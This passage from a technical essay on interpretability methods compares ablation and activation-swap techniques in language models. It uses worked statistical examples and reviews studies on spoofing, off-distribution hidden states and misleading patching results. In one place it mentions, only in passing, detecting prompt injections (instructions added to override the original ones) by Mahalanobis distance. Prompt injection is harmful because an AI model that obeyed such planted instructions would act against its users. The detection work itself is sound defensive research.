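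A researcher can reduce spoofing while keeping natural values by running the same base input with many donors, averaging the output distributions, and computing the divergence once from that average. In the two-input example, half of the donors would give one label and half the other, so the average would be 50–50 and the divergence would return to 1 bit. Because KL divergence is convex, averaging the outputs first never gives a larger figure than averaging the divergences. It can even give a smaller figure than the optimal constant, since there may be no single constant that produces the averaged output. The proof does not rule this out because it concerns the average loss over single runs. The method requires a separate run of the later layers for every donor.

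### A test on indirect objects

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, a task researchers have studied in great detail. A prompt names two people, repeats the giver's name, and stops before the receiver's name, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave the ball to". The model should continue with "Tom". GPT-2 Small can do this.

In counterfactual ablation, the donor is a version of the base prompt that differs only in what the task is about. For this task, the natural donor has the same wording but different, randomly chosen names. The replacement value then keeps most of the information about the base prompt and inserts little that contradicts the rest. Li and Janson regard this as the best of the earlier ways to isolate deletion. But someone has to construct a suitable donor for each task, which may be impossible for behaviour more general than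 a puzzle about names.

They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 multi-layer perceptrons in turn and measured the loss gap, the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output after the ablation. For each kind of replacement, the table gives the average gap, the optimal gap as a percentage of that replacement's gap for the median component, and how closely the replacement's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

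| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, resampling gives a gap more than five times as large as optimal ablation does. By Li and Janson's reasoning, over 80% of that gap is spoofing. The figures for resampling and mean ablation also fit the distance calculation fairly well. Taken at face value, the two medians imply that resampling has nearly twice the effect of mean ablation, although its average gap is only 1.4 times as large.

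The methods differ less in how they rank components. Resampling and mean ablation agree with counterfactual ablation almost equally well, so the choice between them makes little difference to a researcher who only wants to know which components matter most. Zero ablation is clearly worse. Optimal ablation agrees best, but its lead is harder to interpret because counterfactual ablation only approximates what Li and Janson want to measure. The two agree closely on the median component, yet the average counterfactual gap is about eight times the optimal one, so they must disagree greatly on a few components. These may be the ones that carry the names, where another prompt's names would push the model furthest toward a wrong answer.

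The experiment puts resampling at a disadvantage because its prompts vary in length and wording, so the words of a random donor don't line up with those of the base. Resampling may then replace a component's value at a name with its value at a verb. Counterfactual donors avoid this because they share nearly all their words with the base. Hardly any words line up between two random passages of the Pile, so this kind of spoofing should be at least as common when values are swapped between them.

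The differences grow when the replacements cover most of the model. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour by itself, and test it by replacing everything else. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the same task, Li and Janson's loss gap with optimal constants was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values.

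Li and Janson also examined a circuit that earlier researchers had built by hand from a detailed study of the mechanism. Under the other kinds of replacement, an automatic search found circuits with fewer connections and a gap 84–85% lower than the handmade circuit's. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the handmade one by only 29%. If the handmade circuit contains the important parts, as Li and Janson think, the older methods overstated its gap because of spoofing by the parts left out.

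### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work doesn't show a clear winner. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits using counterfactual, mean and optimal replacements in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They scored each method by how far its circuits' behaviour was from the full model's, with zero as the best score. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, circuits found with counterfactual values scored 0.03, against 0.29 for means and 0.30 for optimal constants. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the scores were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 respectively.

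However, the scoring also used counterfactual values, which favours circuits found in the same way, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected this result. A fairer test comes from a model that they trained to contain a known circuit, which let them check each method against the truth. They measured how reliably a method ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the same search method, means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73. On this evidence, optimal constants do not always beat means, nor do counterfactual values always beat the other two. The benchmark did not include random donors or constants fitted together with the circuit, which is how Li and Janson prefer to fit them.

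Some findings hold under more than one kind of replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six tasks in five models and found that zeroing a task's own circuit of attention heads and perceptrons did little more damage than zeroing another task's. With one of its two methods for finding circuits, the difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Repeating the experiments with mean activations instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

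Other results depend completely on the replacement. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by counterfactual ablation for a task about the documentation of computer functions, then retested them using means as the replacement values. Circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The circuits that withstood the change were generally those that kept most of the model, which suggests that the choice of replacement matters more when more of the model is replaced. Swapping ten directions at one position is a small replacement by comparison, but the lens is most sensitive to those directions, so we can't assume that the choice is harmless there.

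### What each replacement can show

One reply to these disagreements is that no replacement is right in general, because the choice of replacement helps define the task. Mueller and colleagues make this point about counterfactual inputs. If the donor prompt replaces one of the two names with a random name, the experiment tests how the model chooses the correct name over a random one. If the donor prompt swaps the two names instead, the experiment tests how the model determines which of them is the receiver. A component that recognizes which names appear in the prompt could matter in the first experiment but not in the second.

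In the three-module model, zero ablation and resampling give conflicting results that are both correct. Zero ablation shows that the model can do without M2, but only resampling reveals that the model uses M2 whenever M2 seems to be working. Redwood Research says zero ablation fails here because it makes M2 look irrelevant. Li and Janson consider zero an accurate way to measure deletion in a model trained with dropout, because the model has learned to treat a zero as the absence of information. They don't recommend dropout for this purpose, though, since it encourages the model to spread the same computation over many components.

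Each replacement therefore suits a different question:

- Zero ablation shows what happens when a component adds nothing to the running sum. This is a sensible thing to ask if one wants to rebuild a behaviour from a few parts, but zero means little for a subspace whose values are normally far from it.
- Mean ablation shows whether the model needs a value to vary with the input, provided that the later layers cope well with the average.
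- Optimal ablation shows how well the model could do without the information.
- Counterfactual ablation shows whether a component carries the particular difference between two matched inputs.
- Resampling from random donors shows whether it matters to the model which input a value came from.

The last question comes up whenever someone claims that two sets of internal values are interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a text. They found that the circuits for common and rare tokens differ in structure. To test whether the computations also differed, they swapped internal representations between prompts with common tokens and prompts with rare ones, and found that the representations were interchangeable. Substituting a constant could not have shown this, because the claim was about values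 that the model produces.

Belrose and colleagues use the swap to test whether the lens and the model react in the same way when the contents of the principal subspace change, rather than to measure how much the model would lose without it. The replacement values therefore have to be meaningful to both. If a donor's values make the lens favour "dog", the test is whether they make the model favour "dog" as well. This relies on the first form of what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the donor's values lead the model to treat the base input as a different one. The second form, in which the donor's values contradict what the complement still holds about the base input, remains a problem because the later layers may then respond in ways unrelated to their normal operation.

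## Is the swapped hidden state still on-distribution?

Belrose and colleagues write that the swapped hidden state "should be relatively on-distribution" because the model itself generated the values in it. They don't test this intuition. Their experiment compares how the lens and the model respond to swapped states, but it doesn't compare the swapped states with natural ones.

The paper already uses a measure suitable for checking whether the swapped hidden states are on-distribution. It detects prompt injections (instructions added to a text to override the original ones) with a variant of Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from a cloud of other vectors. On six of nine tasks, this distance separated the tampered prompts from the normal ones almost perfectly, but all the hidden states in that test came from unedited runs.

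It is unclear what "relatively" compares the swapped state with. Zero ablation is the most likely candidate, because an appendix to the paper discusses how zeros can push a network out of its distribution. Mean ablation is the next most likely. The claim then means both that the swapped state is fairly close to the distribution and that it is closer than the other ablations would leave it, and either part could be true without the other.

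### What the argument establishes

Let a be a hidden state's part in the principal subspace, b its part in the complement, and p(a, b) their joint distribution on ordinary text. In a swapped state, b comes from the base input and a from the donor. The researcher draws the donor without regard to the base, so the swapped states follow the distribution

q(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

Summing q over all values of b gives p(a), and summing over a gives p(b), so each part taken alone has the same distribution as before the swap. Belrose and colleagues are right on this point, and it is an advantage over zero or mean ablation.

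The combination is another matter. q equals p only if a and b are independent, and otherwise the gap between them is

KL(p ‖ q) = E[log p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] = I(a; b)

which is the mutual information between the principal subspace and its complement. The mixing of heights and weights had the same effect.

Causal basis extraction (CBE) doesn't ensure that the two parts of the hidden state are independent. Its search keeps the directions at right angles, but the hidden state can still have the same value along two such directions on every text, so that either value determines the other. Unlike neighbor distance minimization, CBE doesn't check for this kind of dependence.

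There is also some reason to expect a hidden state's component in the principal subspace to depend on its component in the complement. The ten principal directions most affect the next-token prediction, and the complement holds most of what the model has recorded about the current token and its context, which the next token depends on. For example, a hidden state whose principal component points towards "butter" will usually have a complement that comes from a text about food.

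### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, x and y, which are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The swap replaces x and keeps y. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) = −½ ln 0.19 = 0.83 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and 0.83 nats are 1.2 bits. The height and weight example lost 0.28 bits.

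To score single states we can use the squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides out the usual variances and correlations:

D² = (h − h̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − h̄) = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

The average of D² over natural states equals the number of dimensions, here 2. The swap makes x and y independent, so the average of xy falls from 0.9 to 0 and the average of D² rises to (1 + 1)/0.19, or about 10.5.

For example, a base state of (1.5, 1.4) has D² = 2.3 and a donor state of (−1.6, −1.5) has D² = 2.6, so both are ordinary. Replacing the base state's first coordinate with the donor's gives (−1.6, 1.4). Neither coordinate is unusual by itself, but D² is now 45, and only about one natural state in six billion has a D² that large.

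Most swaps push the state less far off-distribution than this one, because base and donor often have similar values. About 35% of the swapped states fall outside the ellipse that contains 99% of the natural ones. The other 65% look natural by this measure, so an average over all swaps mixes results from natural-looking states with results from very unusual ones.

Mean ablation sets x to 0, which gives an average D² of 1/0.19, or 5.3. By this measure, the state containing an artificial constant is closer to natural than the state containing a value from the model. The order reverses when the correlation is zero. The swap then gives exactly the natural average of 2, while mean ablation gives 1, which is too small because one entry no longer varies. KL divergence from the natural distribution is lower for the swap at any correlation short of 1, because mean ablation removes all variance along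 x and so makes the divergence infinite. Whether resampling keeps a hidden state closer to the natural distribution than mean ablation does therefore depends on the measure and on how strongly the two parts of the state depend on each other.

### The choice of subspace matters

The covariance matrix of the swapped states is easy to compute. Since the part from the donor and the part from the base are independent, there are no terms that link them:

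Cov(h̃) = PΣP + (I − P)Σ(I − P)

The natural covariance Σ has two further terms, PΣ(I − P) and its transpose. These vanish when the subspace is spanned by eigenvectors of Σ, as the directions found by PCA are. Swapping the top ten principal components in the usual sense would therefore leave every mean, variance and correlation unchanged. If the hidden states were also Gaussian, the swapped states would be exactly on-distribution.

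CBE selects directions by their effect on the lens, so the cross terms can be large. In the earlier example of a lens with an outlier, x and y vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the lens uses only x, yet CBE selects a direction near the diagonal. Swapping x would keep the state on-distribution, because x and y are independent. Swapping the value along the diagonal mixes the large fluctuations of y into x and raises the standard deviation of x from 1 to 7.1. If the values areGaussian, x then lies more than five of its normal standard deviations from zero in nearly half of the swapped states.

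That example is a toy, but Pythia 12B does have outlier dimensions. The swap experiment used Pythia 160M, and one would have to compute PΣ(I − P) at each of its layers to see how far the principal subspace is from being spanned by eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ. This calculation needs only the directions and Σ, so the later layers don't have to be run again.

Uncorrelated coordinates can still be dependent, however. If the natural states form a ring around the origin, the two coordinates are uncorrelated, but each one almost determines the other. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), well outside the ring. So a swap along ordinary principal components could still produce combinations that never occur naturally, and checking only the covariance would miss them.

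### The positions around it

So far the hidden state has been a single vector, but the later layers run on one vector per token position, and Belrose and colleagues edit one position at a time. If the base text is a recipe and the donor is a court ruling, the edited position has ten coordinates from the ruling, while the vectors at all earlier positions still come from the recipe. In each later layer, attention at the edited position reads from those earlier positions, and later positions read from the edited one.

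Replacing all 768 dimensions at that position would remove the conflict inside the vector and leave this one in place. If n stands for the hidden states at the other positions, the full gap is

I(a; b, n) = I(a; b) + I(a; n | b)

The second term is the information that the neighbours carry about the principal subspace beyond what the complement already gives. It can't be negative, so a test of edited vectors in isolation can underestimate the mismatch that the later layers receive, but not overstate it. The term may be small at a position that mostly repeats information about its own token, because the neighbours contain little that the swap could contradict, but it is large at a position that summarises the sentence so far.

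### An older form of the objection

Permutation importance, which statisticians have debated for years, is resampling ablation applied to input features instead of hidden states. To find out how much a trained model depends on one feature, the analyst shuffles that feature's column in the dataset, so that each row gets its value from another row, and measures how much the predictions worsen.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues that permuting features can give badly misleading results when the features depend on each other. If a dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column marks men as pregnant as often as women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how that type of model extrapolates.

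The test used artificial data with ten features, where the true answer was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had equal weights, and in one condition the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Across 50 simulated datasets of 2,000 rows each, random forests and small neural networks ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature whose weight was 20% larger. With independent features, the ranking was correct. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

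In a smaller experiment that shows the mechanism, the target depended only on the first of two correlated features. A random forest learned this well where there was data, but its predictions also depended on the second feature in the empty regions where one feature is high and the other low. Shuffling moves many points into those regions, so the irrelevant second feature appears important.

Linear models gave the right ranking at every correlation. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected importance of a feature is

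2β² Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where β is its coefficient and the sum runs over the rows. The other features don't appear in the formula. (The 2 is the same factor that separates resampling from mean ablation.) The point extends to any model that adds up separate functions of a and b. Such a model evaluates each function only at natural values, however odd the pair. The damage comes from computations that combine the two parts.

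In a transformer, the later layers M>ℓ correspond to the trained model, and the principal subspace and its complement correspond to two groups of features. The later layers combine parts of the hidden state through LayerNorm, attention and the multi-layer perceptrons, so the linear case doesn't rule out the problem in general. But a language model trains on vastly more data than a forest with 2,000 rows, and it may extrapolate better. The simulations show that the problem can occur, but not how large it is in Pythia.

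The usual remedy in statistics is to draw the replacement from the conditional distribution p(a | b) instead of the marginal p(a). In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) predict a feature from all the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. They first use the ranks of each feature's values to convert it to a Gaussian scale, because shuffling errors on the original scale can still produce impossible values. They prove that if the features are jointly Gaussian on that scale, the new points follow the original distribution exactly.

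In the two-entry example, the predicted value of x is 0.9y, which is 1.26 for the base state (1.5, 1.4). The donor's x is −1.6, which is 0.25 below the −1.35 predicted from its y. Applying the same error to the base state's prediction gives (1.01, 1.4), whose D² is 2.3, the same as before the edit. But x has moved only from 1.5 to 1.01, because a conditional swap changes only the information in a that isn't in b, here 19% of the variance. Belrose and colleagues want a change large enough to shift the lens's prediction, so a conditional swap may be too weak for their purpose.

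### When is leaving the distribution certain?

The proofs in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) concern which hidden states occur naturally, not how often each occurs. They cover coordinate patching, which copies some entries from one natural state into another. If the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc.

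Their general theorem is that every possible patch stays inside a set only if the set contains all combinations of its coordinate values. The proof builds any such combination by starting with a natural state that has the first value, patching in the second value from a state that has it, then the third, and so on. If every patch stays inside the set, the final combination is inside too. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes, which rules out balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes.

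The theorem allows patches of any selection of coordinates, but the swap always exchanges the same subspace, so a weaker condition is enough. The natural set must contain every pairing of a natural a with a natural b. An upright cylinder meets this condition if the subspace is its axis, even though it isn't a box. Independence is a stronger condition because it also restricts how often each pair occurs.

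"Certain" here means that at least one possible swap will leave the set, not that most will. If natural states fill a disc evenly, only about 9.5% of random swaps end up outside it, but if they lie on the rim, nearly all do. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, every point of the plane is possible, so no swap can leave the set and the theorem identifies no problem, even when a swap raises D² from 2.3 to 45.

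Membership in the set of natural hidden states is also too strict a standard for a language model. There are finitely many texts up to a given length, so a layer has finitely many natural hidden states, and a swapped state will almost never equal one of them. A more useful measure is how far the swapped state lies from regions where natural states are common.

### Measured divergence in other interventions

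Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three methods in real language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average hidden states of two conditions, in order to turn one condition into the other. They applied it to 100 contexts at four token positions in each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few learned directions. They compared 2,000 hidden states from layer 25 of the same model with their reconstructions.
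- Boundless DAS is a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how large each subspace should be. They repeated an existing experiment and compared 1,000 edited hidden states with natural ones.

Grant and colleagues mainly used earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one collection must move to turn it into the other. They took the distance between two samples of natural states as the baseline, since it is also above zero. All three methods produced distances above this baseline, even though interventions of these kinds often produce the expected behaviour. They stress that this divergence doesn't by itself invalidate the methods.

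Mean-difference patching, autoencoders and Boundless DAS all differ from the principal-subspace swap. Mean-difference patching adds the same vector to every state, and an autoencoder introduces approximation error without using a donor. Boundless DAS is the closest because it also exchanges a subspace between two natural states. However, it trains that subspace to produce a particular change in behaviour, and its donors are prompts for the same task. The principal-subspace swap uses random passages from the Pile, which have much less in common. We can conclude that combining values taken from the model doesn't guarantee a natural state, but not that the swap diverges by a similar amount.

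### How to test the swap

The simplest check is to compare the size of an edit with the normal variation between hidden states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a study of how models rate their own certainty with a number, does this for three kinds of edit in Google's Gemma 3.

The edits in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) changed the angle and length of the hidden state by similar amounts at two adjacent token positions, but only the edits at the first position markedly changed the stated confidence. This is good evidence that the effect did not come from general disruption, which should have affected the stated confidence similarly at both positions.

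As a test of whether a swapped state is natural, though, this kind of comparison is almost empty. The swap preserves the average squared length of the hidden states exactly, because the two parts are at right angles and each keeps its own distribution. The swapped state is also never further from the base than the donor is:

‖h̃ − h‖ = ‖P(h′ − h)‖ ≤ ‖h′ − h‖

In the Gaussian example, the base and donor are 4.2 apart, and the swapped state is only 3.1 from the base. The swapped state passes easily, even though its D² is 45.

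#### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account and gives each state a score. It requires a mean and covariance estimated from natural states, and the scores of other natural states as a baseline. The baseline is essential in high dimensions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, flags an activation when its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. But a typical natural state with 768 dimensions has a distance of about √768, or 28, so without some rescaling this threshold would flag nearly every state.

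The swap is also harder to detect in high dimensions. Suppose the hidden states are Gaussian and each of the ten swapped coordinates has a correlation of 0.5 with a different coordinate in the complement. The swap destroys 1.4 nats of mutual information, but it raises the average D² only from 768 to 775, while the standard deviation of D² across natural states is 39. The increase is therefore visible in the mean of thousands of states but not in a single state.

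For Gaussian states, D² is the sum of the complement's own distance, which the swap can't change, and a term for how far the subspace component is from the value the complement predicts. The second term alone is therefore a sharper measure. It averages 10 for unswapped states, and the swap raises that average to 17 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 95 at a correlation of 0.9.

Either version uses only means and covariances. For a subspace spanned by eigenvectors of Σ, the swap leaves the average D² unchanged, however much it changes the finer structure. In the ring example, the centre gets the best possible score even though it contains no data.

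#### Earth mover's distance

Earth mover's distance compares whole collections of points and makes no assumption about their shape, so it would detect points that move off a ring. The test would compare the distance between swapped and natural states with the distance between two separate natural samples of the same size. The samples should come from different texts, because a swapped state shares 758 dimensions with its own base and would otherwise look closer to the natural states than it is.

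The measure doesn't show whether an individual state is on-distribution, and high-variance directions dominate it. In hidden states with a few outlier dimensions, a broken relationship among the small coordinates might add very little to it. The baseline is large when there are few samples relative to the number of dimensions. Grant and colleagues also found that the measure didn't always match how divergent the states looked in a plot.

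#### A trained classifier

Another test is to train a classifier to tell swapped states from natural ones, then evaluate it on states from new texts. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can beat 50% accuracy. In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.9, the best possible classifier would be about 76% accurate. The trained classifier is the most direct test of the gap between the two distributions because its log-odds estimate the logarithm of p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b)), whose average over natural states is the mutual information.

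The classifier has to be able to combine the two parts. Logistic regression scores a weighted sum of the entries, so its best fit would give every state a probability of 50%, because the two collections have the same average. A small neural network could learn products of coordinates, but its failure would show only that this network could not separate the collections with this much data. If it succeeded, it might be using a difference that the later layers ignore. Unlike the other tests, the classifier can also take the neighbouring positions as input, and so detect the second kind of mismatch.

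#### A generative model of hidden states

The most ambitious test would be to train a model of the distribution of hidden states. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic samples, on a billion hidden states from the middle layers of two Llama models. The largest diffusion model for the one-billion-parameter Llama had 3.3 billion parameters.

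Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of two collections. For the Llama model, states from the generative model were 0.53 from real states, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real states. Sparse autoencoder reconstructions were 1.99 from real states. The generative model is thus good but imperfect, and it might be less good than these figures suggest because Fréchet distance ignores other differences between the distributions.

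Luo and colleagues repair edited states by adding noise and letting their model remove it, which pulls the states back towards natural ones. One could test swapped states by measuring whether they move further under this treatment than natural states do. One could also compute a density for each state and check whether the swapped states fall within the range of the natural ones. A high density isn't enough, because in a Gaussian with 768 dimensions the density is highest at the mean, where natural states practically never occur.

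The model treats each token position separately, so it can't detect whether a swapped hidden state conflicts with those at neighbouring positions. It was also trained on Llama hidden states, so testing the original experiment would require a new model for Pythia 160M.

#### Distance and misleading results

Measuring how far a swapped hidden state lies from the model's normal hidden states would help show whether it is on-distribution, but not whether the experiment's result is misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether interventions mislead in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. They planted hidden pathways, which are computations that are inactive on every test prompt but that an intervention can switch on. The 1.4 million interventions they ran included full replacements of a hidden state, mean-difference patches and versions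 of distributed alignment search, but not the principal-subspace swap.

One study took interventions that produced the expected answer and tested whether distance from natural states could separate misleading ones, which relied on a planted pathway, from sound ones. Each measure was scored by how often it gave a misleading intervention a higher distance than a sound one, where 0.5 is chance. Distance to the nearest natural state and distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states both scored between 0.20 and 0.62. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, the task and the type of pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, the first two measures scored below chance in every model, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the sound ones.

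## When does an unnatural hidden state mislead?

A swapped hidden state misleads only if the later layers respond to its unnatural part in a way that is relevant to the claim under test. It can therefore lie far from every natural state and still lead to a correct conclusion. Grant and colleagues divide divergences into harmless and "pernicious" ones on this basis, and stress that the same divergence can be harmless to one claim and harmful to another.

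### Divergence that makes no difference

The simplest harmless case is a change that the next computation discards. Suppose the next step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, and the unnatural part of the state is a vector v with Wv = 0. Then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the result is the same as if v were absent. The vectors with this property form the null-space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any function ψ, such as all the later layers together. A vector v lies in the behavioural null-space of ψ, relative to a set X of hidden states, if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

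If adding v to a hidden state doesn't change the output of the later layers ψ, v is harmless only to claims about ψ as a whole. One layer inside ψ may respond to v before another removes the difference, so a claim about the first layer could be wrong. A researcher might also add v on purpose to check that it doesn't change ψ's output.

A transformer's hidden state has few directions like this. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined the hidden state after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no subspace that all the later components ignore. LayerNorm subtracts anything added equally to every entry, but that is only one direction out of 768. In practice, then, a divergence is rarely completely harmless, though it can be nearly so.

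The other harmless case is an unusual combination that stays within the same decision boundary. Grant and colleagues imagine two variables, a and b, that vary together, where b affects the output only through its sign. If b is about 1 when a is low and about 4 when a is high, giving a high-a state the b of a low-a state creates a pair that never occurs naturally. But 1 and 4 are both positive, so the output doesn't change, and the swap doesn't harm an experiment that looks for the directions that matter.

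This case does little to prevent misleading results from the principal-subspace swap, because the swap is evaluated by comparing whole probability distributions, not just the most likely token. If a logit falls from 4 to 1, the same token may remain the most likely, but the probabilities change and so does the KL divergence.

### Hidden pathways

A hidden pathway, like those that Liu and Chen planted, can be as small as a single unit. Grant and colleagues give the example of a network with four inputs and three units. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

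unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A and a score of zero means class B. There are four natural hidden states, two in each class, and unit 3 is zero in all of them. The last row of the table shows an edited state.

| Hidden state | Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
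|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 1, 0] | A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| [0, 1, 1, 0] | A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| [0, 0, 1, 0] | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 1, 1, 0] | swapped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |

Grant and colleagues use the network to show how mean-difference patching can fail. The average class-A state minus the average class-B state is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. Adding this to [0, 0, 1, 0] gives [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5], which scores 0.5. The edit changes the classification from B to A, as intended, but the entire score comes from unit 3, which does not affect the classification of any natural state.

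The last row of the table adapts their example to a swap. Copying the first coordinate of [1, 0, 1, 0] into [0, 1, 1, 0] gives [1, 1, 1, 0]. Its score of 2.0 is four times the highest natural score, and unit 3 contributes half of it. Both original states belong to class A, every coordinate has a value that the network produces, and the class doesn't change, so the decision would give a researcher no reason to be suspicious. She would conclude that the first coordinate adds 1.5 to the score of the base state, although it would add only 0.5 without unit 3.

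The opposite swap copies the first coordinate of [0, 1, 1, 0] into [1, 0, 1, 0] and gives [0, 0, 1, 0], a natural state of class B. Both original states are in class A, but the swap involves no hidden pathway, and the change of class is sound evidence that the network uses the first coordinate.

Suppose the four natural states are equally common and the researcher draws the base and the donor independently. Of the 16 pairs, ten leave the base unchanged and four turn it into another natural state. The other two give unnatural states, and only one of these, [1, 1, 1, 0], activates unit 3. The hidden pathway is active in just that one swap out of 16, yet it accounts for 31% of the total change in score. So averaging over many swaps, as Belrose and colleagues do, doesn't remove the problem if the rare failures are large.

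Grant and colleagues propose a practical test for whether an edited state's divergence from natural states is harmless. They find the natural states nearest to the edited one, fit a flat surface through them, and take the difference between the edited state and its projection onto that surface. They then add this difference to many natural states. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, they classify the divergence as harmless.

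For [1, 1, 1, 0], with the two class-A states as neighbours, the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Adding it to [0, 1, 1, 0] raises the score from 0.5 to 2.25, so the test correctly flags the swap. But adding it to [0, 0, 1, 0] leaves the score at zero, so the test would have missed the swap if the evaluation set had contained only states like this one.

### Dormant changes

An edit can also have an effect that stays invisible until the context changes. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to their network and a number c that stands for the context. The network now computes three outputs and picks the largest, with ties going to the class that comes first:

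A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

Mean-difference patching produces a state in which unit 3 is 0.5 and the other units are zero. Outputs A and B are both 0.25, and output C is c − 0.5. If c is below 0.75, the network picks A, as the researcher wanted. If c is above 0.75, it picks C. A natural state can't produce C until c exceeds 1.25, because unit 3 is inactive and output C has to exceed at least 0.25. At c = 1, the edited state makes the network pick C, which no natural state would do, but the edit looks successful in every test with c below 0.75.

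A language model's context is the rest of the text, and random passages of the Pile vary it much more than the fixed sentence templates common in this field. A dormant change is therefore more likely to show up somewhere in the experiment, though it may still be hard to recognise in an average. Measuring only at the edited position would also miss any change in the predictions at later positions.

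No one can test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and checking whether an intervention's effect depends on the context.

### Contributions that normally cancel

A swap can mislead even when the later layers are linear and have no silent units. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

determines the decision, and h₁ equals h₂ in every natural state. The first two terms cancel, so the decision depends only on h₃ and h₄. Let the base be [1, 1, 1, 1], with y = 1, and the donor [3, 3, −1, −1], with y = −1. Copying only h₂ gives [1, 3, 1, 1], with y = −1. The edited state has the donor's answer, as though h₂ had carried it.

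Copying h₁ and h₂ together gives [3, 3, 1, 1] and y = 1, which correctly shows that the pair has no effect. The error arises when the subspace includes only one of two values that normally cancel. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, but note that it could occur when the activations vary in only a few dimensions.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues describe a similar effect and argue that it is common. They consider a direction that combines two others:

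- A causally disconnected direction varies between inputs, but changing the value along it has no effect on the output.
- A dormant direction has nearly the same value on all natural inputs, but changing that value would affect the output.

Swapping the value along either direction leaves the output unchanged. The first direction varies between the base and the donor but has no connection to the output. The second can affect the output, but the base and donor have the same value along it. A direction halfway between them has a component along each, so its value differs between the base and donor, and swapping that value changes the output.

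Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the signal. If the donor's input is x′, swapping h₃ gives the output x′, as expected. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃ at all, gives the hidden state

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is again (x′ − x) + x = x′. The difference between the two inputs in h₁ has leaked into h₂, where it corrects the output by exactly the right amount.

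Both swaps move the state off the natural distribution, which is the line of states (x, 0, x). The swap along h₃ lands 0.71|x′ − x| from that line, while the illusory swap lands only 0.61|x′ − x| from it. Liu and Chen found that in language models, too, the misleading intervention is sometimes closer to natural states.

#### Names in a sentence

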